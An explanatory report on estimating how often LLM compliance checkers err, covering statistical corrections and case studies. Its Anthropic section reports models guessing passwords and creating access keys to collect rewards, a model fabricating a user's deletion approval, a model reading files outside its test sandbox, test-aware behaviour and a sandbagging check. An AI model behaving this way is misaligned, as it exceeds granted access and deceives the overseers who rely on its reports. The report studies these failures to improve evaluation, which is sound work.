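| Two checkers on two groups of items | Error rates and prevalence | Independent errors, the same error rates in both groups, different prevalence, better than chance | Breaches in one group are subtler |
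| Three or more checkers (Dawid-Skene) | Error rates and prevalence | Independent errors, better than chance | All misread the same article or miss the same annex |
| Five or more runs of one model | Error rates, often within a wide range | Better than chance, and variation between items that fits the assumed curves | The model repeats the same misreading |
| Pairs of opposite statements | A minimum for shared errors | Exactly one statement in each pair is true | The documentation contradicts itself |
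| Ranking by disagreement | An order for human review | Errors are more common where checkers disagree | Shared mistakes go to the end of the queue |

The methods that assume least give only a minimum error rate or an order in which to review findings, but a company can already use them to reject a poor checker or schedule its reviewers' work. Nearly all the methods that estimate an actual error rate assume that checkers make independent errors, which was clearly not true of the panels in Kohli and in Li and colleagues. A company can make independence somewhat more plausible by giving each checker a different model, a separate search for evidence and a different wording of the requirement. None of these studies tested whether that works for compliance checks.

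A little outside evidence can distinguish between the two cases in the table of three checkers when the verdicts alone can't. In one case, 42% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and in the other, 0.1% were. If an expert read ten unanimous items chosen at random, the chance of finding no error would be about 0.4% in the first case and 99% in the second. Reviewers who read only the items on which checkers disagree would never get this evidence.

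## Correcting a checker with a small sample of expert labels

Ten expert labels may be enough to expose a shared mistake. With a couple of hundred, a company can estimate how often its checker misses breaches and how often it reports false ones, then use those rates to estimate the true number of breaches. Researchers have tested methods for doing this on LLM judges of chatbot answers, exam questions and offensive comments, but apparently not on compliance files.

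### From the flag rate to the breach rate

In the first section's example, the checker flags 18% of the items although only 10% are breaches. The flag rate is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), as in the previous section. Solving for the prevalence gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

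With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a flag rate of 18% corrects to 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. If the specificity is 85% instead, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At 82% specificity, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

The company has to estimate both rates from expert labels, so the uncertainty in those labels makes the corrected estimate uncertain too. Suppose a checker reads 100,000 chatbot conversations and flags 18% of them, and experts label 200 chosen at random. They find 20 breaches, 18 of which the checker flagged, and 180 compliant conversations, 162 of which it passed. The corrected estimate is 10%, but a checker with a specificity of 87% could easily have produced the same counts.

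Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let p be the prevalence, f the flag rate, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, n the number of items the checker has read, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of breaches and compliant items among the labels. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

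[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For the 200 labels, this gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. Nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most items are compliant and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated as if the judge's verdicts were all correct almost never did.

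The 200 expert labels also give an estimate of the breach rate without the checker. Experts found 20 breaches in 200 conversations, or 10%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. This interval is narrower than the corrected one, so using the checker's 100,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise. The standard correction uses the labels only to measure the checker's accuracy and leaves out how many conversations the experts labeled as breaches.

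Lee and colleagues calculated that a checker with 90% sensitivity and specificity improves on the labels alone only if the prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. They also looked at seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

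### Prediction-powered inference

A method called prediction-powered inference uses the labels both to measure the checker and to count breaches. It takes the checker's average over all the items and corrects it by the checker's average error on the labelled ones. If a breach or flag counts as 1 and a compliant item or pass as 0, the estimate is

average verdict on the unlabelled items + average of (expert label − verdict) on the labelled items

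In the example, the checker flagged 36 of the 200 labelled conversations, and the experts found 20 breaches. The checker therefore overstates the rate by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 18% gives a corrected rate of 10%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains when this correction helps. If the checker has read a very large number of items, the remaining uncertainty comes from how much its errors vary from item to item, so the correction improves on the labels alone only if those errors vary less than the labels do. Here they vary slightly more, because the checker makes as many mistakes as there are breaches.

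A tuned version avoids the problem. It starts from the experts' breach rate and adjusts it for an unrepresentative sample:

experts' breach rate + λ × (flag rate on the unlabelled items − flag rate on the labelled items)

Suppose the experts had found 24 breaches (12%) in their sample, and the checker had flagged 22% of the sample but only 18% of the other cases. The sample probably contains a higher share of breaches than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With a λ of 1, which is the plain method, the company subtracts the full 4 points, while with a λ of 0 it uses only the expert labels. The best value for this checker is about 0.49, which brings the estimate to 10%. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than the labels alone, though in practice the company has to estimate λ too.

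The table compares the methods for 200 random labels and a true breach rate of 10%.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard correction | ± 5.2 |
| Expert labels alone | ± 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | ± 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ± 3.2 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the plain method has strictly smaller variance than the standard correction in large samples.

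### Labels from another batch

The standard correction has an advantage when a company wants to reuse old labels. Suppose experts labelled first drafts of technical documentation, half of which breached a requirement. The checker from the example flags 50% of them, so its average error is zero. The company then runs the checker on final drafts, of which 10% are breaches, and it flags 18%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of zero and gives 18%. The standard correction gives the correct figure of 10%, because it relies only on the checker's sensitivity and specificity, which are the same for both batches in this example.

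In real files, a checker's error rates may well differ depending on whose work it is checking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the size of this effect for LLM judges. Two judges graded answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller (0.40 and 0.52).

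J is also the denominator of the standard correction, so a low J magnifies any mistake. An error of one point in the specificity shifts the estimated prevalence by (1 − p)/J points. At a prevalence of 10%, the shift is 1.1 points for the checker in the example (J = 0.8) and 4.5 points for a checker with a J of 0.2. In the biology test, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

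Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. A provider comparing two products, or this year's files with last year's, therefore needs some expert labels for each product or year. A provider that changes its checker needs fewer new labels, because it can run the new version on files that experts have already labelled.

### Two methods from 2026

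Sometimes a company only needs to show that breaches are rarer than some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that caps the risk of certifying a system that should have failed, for instance at 5%. The test first converts the limit on breaches into a limit on flags. For the checker in the example, a 5% limit on breaches becomes a flag rate limit of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the labels.

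Suppose the labelled sample has 10 breaches, of which the checker flagged nine, and 190 compliant items, of which it flagged 19. The threshold falls from 14% to about 10.5%. A checker with a 10% false-alarm rate flags 10% of items even when there are no breaches, so almost no system could pass. This makes the test useless with this checker, although the cap on wrong certificates still holds.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely to certify a good system than a test based on the expert labels alone. With a true breach rate of 2% and a checker sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%. Their main simulation had an easier target, a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 checker verdicts. On real data (offensive comments and unsafe chatbot answers), their test kept wrong certificates to about 5% and beat the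 test based on human labels alone when the checker was good. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the good systems, especially with poor checkers. Feng and colleagues' test, however, shows the checker's error rates explicitly, which helps in choosing a checker.

The guarantee assumes that the human labels are correct and that both samples come from the same source. It is also approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less precise with very few labels or very rare failures. Many compliance teams will face at least one of these conditions.

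*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to estimate the failure rate more accurately. It finds the failure rate, checker sensitivity and checker false-alarm rate that together best fit all the data, while keeping the checker's two rates within plausible ranges. These ranges could come from outside knowledge of the checker, but the published version calculates them from the labelled sample, as intervals that should contain the true rate with 75% probability. If a checker caught 18 of 20 breaches, the range for its sensitivity would be about 78% to 94%, and more labels would narrow it.

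The restriction prevents the estimate from relying on an implausible explanation of the data when there are few labels. On the same kinds of data as Feng and colleagues used, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same as adding 10% more labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%.

A range that excludes the true value biases the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. Under the formula that Shen and colleagues derive for fixed values, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate at 10% prevalence biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. Their theory does not cover ranges learned from the same labels used for the estimate. For a company with 200 labels, the ungrouped version is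 a modest improvement that probably isn't worth much extra complexity.

### Why correction saves at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all these methods. If the labels come from a random sample, an unbiased method can make each one worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the checker, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.39, so 200 labels are worth at most 328, however many conversations the checker reads.

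Their main theorem applies when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge is also right at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A compliance checker is no more accurate than the model when its error rate is at least as high as the breach rate. The checker in the example just meets this condition, since both rates are 10%.

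A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 1% of items are breaches, and the checker makes as many mistakes as there are breaches. The most useful such checker catches every breach and raises one false alarm for each, so every item it passes is compliant and half the items it flags are breaches. The number of expert labels needed is proportional to the remaining variance, which is q(1 − q) for an item with breach probability q. Without the checker, the variance is about 0.01 per item. With it, 2% of items have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.005, or half as much.

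A judge that makes only a fraction ε of the model's errors can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε, rather than 2. With a quarter of the model's errors, the reduction could in principle reach a factor of eight. In the 1,000-item example, if a checker caught all 100 breaches and raised 25 false alarms, 200 labels would be as informative as 900 without the checker. Such judges are plausible where checking is much easier than doing the task, as when a program looks for a log entry. They are less plausible for rare breaches of vague requirements. If 1% of items are breaches, the checker has to be right more than 99% of the time for the maximum reduction to exceed a factor of 2.

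High agreement is not sufficient either, since a program that passes everything saves no labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the possible saving in expert labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on exam questions it was often far lower. The tests date from 2024, but the theorem depends on the relative accuracy of judge and model, so it still holds as both improve. Dorner and colleagues also show that, without correction, a judge that scores strictly better models by comparing their answers with its own can rank them in reverse, because each of the judge's mistakes that a better model avoids counts as a disagreement.

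### Which items to label

The theorem applies to labels drawn at random from all items. A company that already has the checker's verdicts can do better by drawing separate random samples of flags and passes. With 100 of each, the experts in the chatbot example would find about 50 breaches among the flags and one among the passes. Weighting each group's breach rate by its share of all items gives 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2%, or 10%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. Without the checker, the experts would need to label about 550 random items to get the same margin. Omitting the weights would give 51 breaches in 200 labels, or 26%.

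The margin of 2.5 points is too narrow because it is based on only one or two misses. Sampling only the flags would be worse, since it would leave out all the misses. In the 1,000-item example, the checker passed 820 items, including 10 misses. A random sample of 100 passes has about a 73% chance of including at least one miss. The table shows what the company would conclude if its reviewers had also read all 180 flags and correctly confirmed 90. The true sensitivity is 90%.

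| Misses found in 100 passes | Probability | Estimated misses in all 820 passes | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 8 | 92% |
| 2 | 24% | 16 | 85% |
| 3 | 9% | 25 | 79% |

A sample with no misses is the result most likely to mislead. At the usual 95% confidence level, there could still be as many as 22 misses among the 820 passes, and sensitivity could be as low as 80%. The company should report that upper limit instead of zero. It would need to read about 210 passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses.

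A plan for 200 labels might start with a pilot. Lee and colleagues suggest using about ten labelled breaches and ten labelled compliant items to estimate roughly how often the checker errs in each direction, then deciding how to divide the rest. If reviewers read every flag anyway, most of the remaining labels should go to passes, which must be chosen at random. Reviewers can also label passes that look risky, but should count them separately because including them would make misses look more common than they are.

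The company should also set these labels aside before it chooses a checker or adjusts a prompt. A prompt tuned until it scores well on 200 files will score less well on the next 200. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues require separate data for choosing the checker.

### When labellers share the checker's errors

Every correction described so far treats the expert labels as correct. Experiments on automation bias suggest that if the experts see the checker's verdicts first, they will repeat some of its errors in their labels.

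Suppose experts label all 1,000 items with the checker's verdicts on screen, and accept half of its mistakes. They overlook five of the ten breaches it missed and confirm 45 of its 90 false alarms, so the labels show 140 breaches instead of 100. The checker now appears to have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 95%. The standard correction gives a prevalence of 14% instead of 10%, and nothing in the figures reveals the error. More labels collected this way would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

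Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, studies whether anyone could detect this kind of contamination afterwards. The model treats a judge's score as the sum of the item's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and the judge's own noise. A human reference set, called an anchor, may also contain some of the common error. With at least two judges and two anchors, a formula can estimate how much of it each anchor contains, provided there is only one common error and the remaining errors are independent.

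The usual practice of declaring one anchor clean can fail badly. If that anchor shares the judges' errors, a second contaminated anchor can appear clean in the calculation. Sunkavalli also proves that an error affecting every judge and every anchor equally can't be distinguished from real quality. If the checkers and the experts all read Article 12 as a rule about how long to keep logs, no analysis of their scores will reveal the misreading.

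The formula is not yet a practical remedy. Sunkavalli tried two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and both failed the preliminary test of whether the statistical model fits. If all the scores are on a scale of ordered categories, no number of anchors is enough to determine the contamination. Compliance verdicts such as fulfilled, partially fulfilled and not fulfilled form such a scale.

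Preventing the errors that come from seeing the checker's output is therefore more promising than detecting them. Experts should label a mixed queue of flags and passes without seeing the checker's verdict, its reasons or the passages it selected, since a selection that omits an annex would mislead them too. Sunkavalli did not test blind labelling, and it removes only the errors that the display introduces. An expert and a checker can still independently misread the law in the same way. A second expert, preferably one who did not help write the checker's criteria, could label part of the sample, and the two experts could then settle their disagreements in writing.

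Even a known bias is hard to remove if the reference may share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to correct LLM judges for their preference for long answers. The correction helped where the human reference did not favour length. On a dataset ranked by GPT-4, the method found 58% of the two best answers without the correction and 52% with it. The longer answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may have shared the judge's preference. A long description of a logging system raises the same question, because it may contain more evidence or merely impress both the checker and the expert.

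### A reliable rate and a doubtful finding

A correction can make the breach rate trustworthy without making any single finding more reliable. After the correction, the company knows that about 100 of its 1,000 items are breaches. But half of the 180 flags are still wrong, and the company cannot tell from the calculation which flags those are, or which of the items that passed are breaches.

The rate is enough for some decisions. If a company learns that its chatbot breaks the refund policy in 10% of conversations, give or take 3 percentage points, it knows it has to fix the chatbot. It needs to know which conversations were affected only if it wants to compensate the customers. The provider of the applicant-ranking tool, however, has to establish whether its own logs meet Article 12, and the checker's average accuracy on other companies' files is weak evidence about that.

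An overall average can also hide differences between requirements. The checker's overall sensitivity of 90% could mean that it caught 68 of 70 record-keeping breaches (97%) but only 22 of 30 data-quality breaches (73%). A random sample of 200 labels contains about 20 breaches, of which perhaps six would concern data quality, far too few to measure the checker's sensitivity on that requirement. A company that wants to rely on the checker for one requirement and not for another has to label enough breaches of each. If real breaches are scarce, it may have to plant some, though planted breaches may be easier to find.

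## How human review has worked in companies and public agencies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has an LLM judge grade each new model's behaviour and has people read some of the material. It describes the procedure in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from September and covers one model with two levels of safeguards. The judge applies Anthropic's own standards instead of a law, but the human reviewers, like a compliance team with 100,000 chatbot conversations, have far more text than they can read.

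### People checking an AI judge at Anthropic

Anthropic's main behavioural test uses about 2,100 scenarios, such as a request for help with fraud or a task the model could finish faster by skipping a required approval. One model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and the model under test responds. This produces about 4,100 sessions per tested model, which Claude Mythos 5 then scores on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, since the averages depend on which scenarios it chose.

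The full alignment assessment of the model generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read "hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means". Anthropic does not give the exact number or explain the sampling, and its account of the assessment does not give the rate at which the experts disagreed with the judge. If the experts had read 300 sessions chosen at random from those the judge passed and found no problems, they could have said with 95% confidence that the judge missed problems in no more than about 1% of the sessions it passed. A sample of unknown design does not support such an estimate, although the experts may have found more problems than they would have in a random sample if they chose suspicious sessions.

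The table shows four of the checks in which people took part.

| What people checked | How Anthropic chose the items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the alignment assessment | "A variety of means" | No count of corrected grades |
| Training episodes in which the model operates a computer | Not stated | About half of the training environments temporarily removed from future runs |
| Findings about the model's unspoken reasoning | From transcripts that monitoring had flagged | No sign of significant misalignment |
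| Successful attacks on the model in a web browser | All of them | All in low-severity scenarios |

The second check had the largest consequences. During training, software rewards the model for completing tasks. People who read the records noticed that some tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password, and that the model earned rewards by guessing common ones such as "admin123" or by creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a separate test for this behaviour. Every Claude model tested tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions in about 20% of runs. A full audit found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded such shortcuts or did not block them.

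Checking individual grades might not have exposed this fault, because the reward itself was wrong. The doubtful question about deduplication in Virgolin and colleagues' challenge was similar, since the judge applied its criterion as written. Anthropic had tested the environments before using them, but the older models it tested with could not find some of the shortcuts. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests. A compliance team that replaces its checker or tightens its criteria has the same reason to recheck files it has already approved.

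Reading completions at random is a poor way to find very rare behaviour. Anthropic's automated monitoring of a model's use inside the company found it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and fabricated a quotation from the user giving it. Someone reading at random would need to read about 30,000 completions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Reviewers therefore depend on the monitor to select what they read, and they will rarely see kinds of misbehaviour that it does not flag.

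Outside testers caught some of what Anthropic's own tests missed. In one of thousands of trials, a partner organisation observed the model reading files outside the sealed-off area set up for the test. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same without anyone noticing. It could find this only because it had kept the transcripts. Another outside tester, the security company Gray Swan, found that Anthropic had published results in which some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering.

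Anthropic randomly sampled 800 transcripts to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. A grader model scored the transcripts for signs of this, and none scored above 1 out of 10. The sampling is sound, but the result depends on the grader, and Anthropic does not report how often the grader misses such signs.

Mythos 5, the judge in the behavioural test, also reviewed a draft of the alignment chapter, with access to many of the company's internal messages. It called the draft accurate but objected that it described some observations by outside partners only in general terms and that its list of known gaps was incomplete. Anthropic published these objections with a reply, which is more than most audit reports offer. The approval is weaker evidence than the objections, because a model that misjudged a session would probably miss the same error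 in a chapter based on that judgement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on an earlier model's card, similarly notes that most of the evaluators came from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The successor model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of its audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The judge gives such a score when the model seems to treat the situation as a test and lets this influence what it does. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. More human reading would not solve this problem, because a reviewer could confirm every grade in such a test and still not know how the model behaves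 when it thinks the situation is real.

### Automated tools at the largest UK audit firms

Financial auditors have used automated tools for longer. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC how they approve and monitor these tools. Most of the tools were conventional data analysis, such as software that searches all of a company's accounting entries for unusual ones. Some used machine learning, but generative AI was still limited to assistants such as chatbots.

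The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that all six firms tested centrally approved tools before wider use, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result or by reading its code. Many tools also went through a pilot, sometimes on lower-risk audits. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, while the others relied on training and guidance material to explain them. At some firms, tools that predated the approval process had never been through it.

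Once a tool was in use, firms mostly counted how many audit teams used it, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. The FRC found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact". The firms had evidence that their tools processed data correctly, but no systematic evidence that auditors who used them missed fewer errors. An auditor can still dismiss an important entry that a tool has correctly flagged.

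Teams may use a tool only because head office expects it, so high usage does not show that the tool helps them catch errors. A firm could learn more from its pilots by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams, then having inspectors look for missed errors without knowing which teams had it. Serious errors are rare in most audits, so a small pilot might not show a difference unless the inspectors planted errors.

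The firms also had fairly informal ways of deciding when a tool needed new approval. Most repeated the approval process only after the tool changed, and they typically relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. Two firms asked these people to confirm once a year that nothing significant had changed, and one required new approval at least every three years. Reapproving a compliance checker only after it changes is risky, because the vendor may update the underlying language model without telling anyone, and an amendment to the AI Act can make the checker's verdicts wrong even if its software stays the same.

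These findings describe practice in 2024, when the firms were already planning extra approval steps for AI. The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits alongside the review. It has since added guidance on generative AI and AI agents, the first from any audit regulator in the world according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. The FRC also used an AI tool to convert the review into a web page, with a warning at the top that nobody has checked the conversion and that the PDF is the official version. This is a good way to publish unreviewed output because readers know it hasn't been checked.

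### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software compared claimants' statements with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, in addition to repayment.

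The state later re-examined the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,000 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

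A figure of 93% also appears in many accounts of MiDAS. It comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the automated findings.

The error rate was about half as high when staff took part, but this does not show that staff prevented half of the errors, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Employees may, for instance, have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, and a reply gives both people and software more information. The comparison also covers only people found to have committed fraud, so it can't show how much real fraud either process missed or how often staff stopped a false accusation before it became a finding.

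Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a process that involved staff. "Some staff involvement" could mean a proper investigation or a single click, and the published totals do not separate the two. They also do not show whether the employee saw the original wage records or only the software's summary, or had the time and authority to drop the accusation. Under the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement, some of these cases might well count as solely automated. If the agency had recorded what each employee looked at and changed, the state could have compared the error rates for different kinds of review.

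In the fully automated cases, only the claimant could have corrected the finding, and claimants often did not know about it. MiDAS also treated a claimant's failure to respond as evidence of guilt. A compliance checker does something similar when it reports a breach because its search found no relevant passage. Michigan might have avoided many of its errors if the system had included a third result, "no answer received", that sent the case to an employee. The agency ended the fully automated findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle with people it had wrongly accused.

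### Invented references in Deloitte Australia's report

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the framework for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their benefit obligations, including the software that automates penalties. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist, some attributed to real academics.

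The department published a corrected version in October. The Associated Press reported that it no longer contained the non-existent works or a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, and that it disclosed that the work had involved a language model on Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not confirm that AI had produced the errors, although language models are well known to invent references.

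Deloitte's reviewers and the department's staff could have read the full text before publication, and either could have insisted on changes. Neither organisation has published a record of who checked the references, so an outsider can't tell whether somebody checked a few that happened to be real or nobody checked any. The first version did not mention the language model, so readers had less reason to suspect that a properly formatted footnote might cite a source that didn't exist.

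These errors were among the easiest to find. An automatic search for each quotation in its source, like Möller's, would have caught the court quotation, and a library catalogue would have exposed the missing books. Real but irrelevant citations, like those in Yoo's experiment, are harder to catch. A team with little time can therefore use software to confirm that each source exists and contains the quoted words, and leave its experts to judge whether the source supports the claim.

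The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That is plausible, since auditors can reach a sound conclusion from interviews and system records and then cite bad references for it. But a reader who finds that some references are invented can no longer rely on the others, and has to find out what the conclusions were based on.

### Unreviewed drug procedures at Purolea

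In this case an AI system wrote compliance documents instead of checking them. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in October 2025 and described the violations in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The owner told inspectors that the company used AI agents to write its product specifications, its procedures and the master records that govern how it makes each product.

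The violation was that nobody at Purolea reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. The FDA does not object to this use of AI as such. The manufacturing rules make a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting its procedures and specifications, so Purolea's quality unit could have seen every document and stopped any of them.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the required quality. The owner replied that the AI agent had never said validation was required. A reviewer could have found every page the agent wrote correct and still not noticed that a requirement was missing. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to start from a list of the regulation's requirements and look for evidence that each was met.

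In the reply, the owner describes something close to the false sense of compliance that Tao and colleagues warned about. But the owner was explaining this to an inspector and had an interest in sharing the blame, so the reply is not strong evidence of what the owner really believed.

If Purolea starts making drugs again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. That would deal with the unread documents, but the reviewer would catch a legal requirement missing from the AI's output only if they knew the law well enough to notice. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation.

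AI was only part of what went wrong. The inspectors saw insects and filth in the building. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and had not reviewed batch records before release. A company that skips ordinary checks will probably skip checks on AI output too, so the case is weak evidence that AI made the company less careful. Purolea had already stopped production when the FDA sent the letter.

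### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications. One of its main products helps companies get a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on their security measures. Customers often ask for such a report before they trust a supplier with their data. In early 2026 an anonymous author called deepdelver, who described their employer as a Delve client, accused the company of faking much of this process. The accusations, made in *Delve*, draw on leaked audit reports and the experience of several clients.

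The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any auditor examined the evidence, and that accounting firms then signed them. According to deepdelver, two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. The platform also allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and published a web page listing security measures for each client before the client had done any work.

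By deepdelver's own account, Delve denied everything when clients asked about the leak and attributed the accusations to jealous competitors. The article gives one side of a dispute and carries less weight than a finding by a court or professional body. Its author is anonymous, which may be a sensible precaution but makes the account harder to assess.

If the allegations are true, the auditor saw a finished conclusion and perhaps little else. In principle the auditor could have changed all of it, since only the auditor can sign the opinion. Delve reportedly told clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. That record could mean that clients fixed their problems before the auditor arrived, or that the auditor never examined the evidence. A buyer might reasonably ask how often the auditor had rejected evidence or demanded more.

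The author's employer also played a part. deepdelver admits that the company adopted ready-made security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. The human reviewer could have changed the text but clicked "accept". The reviewer knew the text was false, so this was not automation bias, and no warning about the limits of AI would have prevented it. The click would look like an ordinary confirmation in an audit trail.

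The case is also weak evidence of how well AI checks compliance. Delve advertised AI agents that collect evidence and write reports, but the author says the product was mostly templates and forms, with almost no AI.

Alleged fabrication calls for different safeguards than the ones that would have helped Purolea or Deloitte. More time, better training and a complete list of requirements help people who are trying to find errors, but someone who intends to deceive can fill in every field of an audit trail, including the reviewer's name and reasons. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the company under review can't easily make up, such as settings that the auditor reads directly from the live system, or a test event that should appear in the company's logs.

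Records can still help settle a dispute of this kind if the parties can't alter them afterwards. They could show whether someone drafted a conclusion before the evidence arrived. Matching wording in two clients' reports would prove little on its own, since auditors use standard text for much of a report, but it would be much harder to explain why two companies with very different systems had matching test results.

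### Why a few cases do not give a rate

People outside the original review exposed all of these problems. Accused claimants challenged Michigan's findings, an academic recognised false references to colleagues' work, inspectors visited Purolea, and a client wrote about Delve. The public rarely hears about errors that reviewers catch before publication, and it doesn't hear about errors that nobody notices. The known cases therefore don't show whether one review in ten fails like this or one in ten thousand.

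The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). That count is little help in estimating how often the agency warns companies that use AI to write their procedures, because the number of such companies it has inspected is unknown. Four letters would mean that it warned 10% of them if it had inspected 40, or 0.1% if it had inspected 4,000. The number is unknown partly because inspectors may not learn that a company uses AI unless somebody tells them, as Purolea's owner did. Some of the other three letters may also concern different uses of AI.

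The reviews in the UK and Michigan come closer to measuring how common a problem is. The FRC questioned the six largest audit firms, so its finding that none formally measured the effect on audit quality describes that whole group in 2024, but not the hundreds of smaller firms. Michigan re-examined tens of thousands of findings, so it could report an error rate. That rate applies to one agency's software, whose rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud, and would be a poor estimate for a compliance checker today. A company can estimate its own error rate on a smaller scale, before anyone is harmed, by having experts re-examine a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original verdicts.
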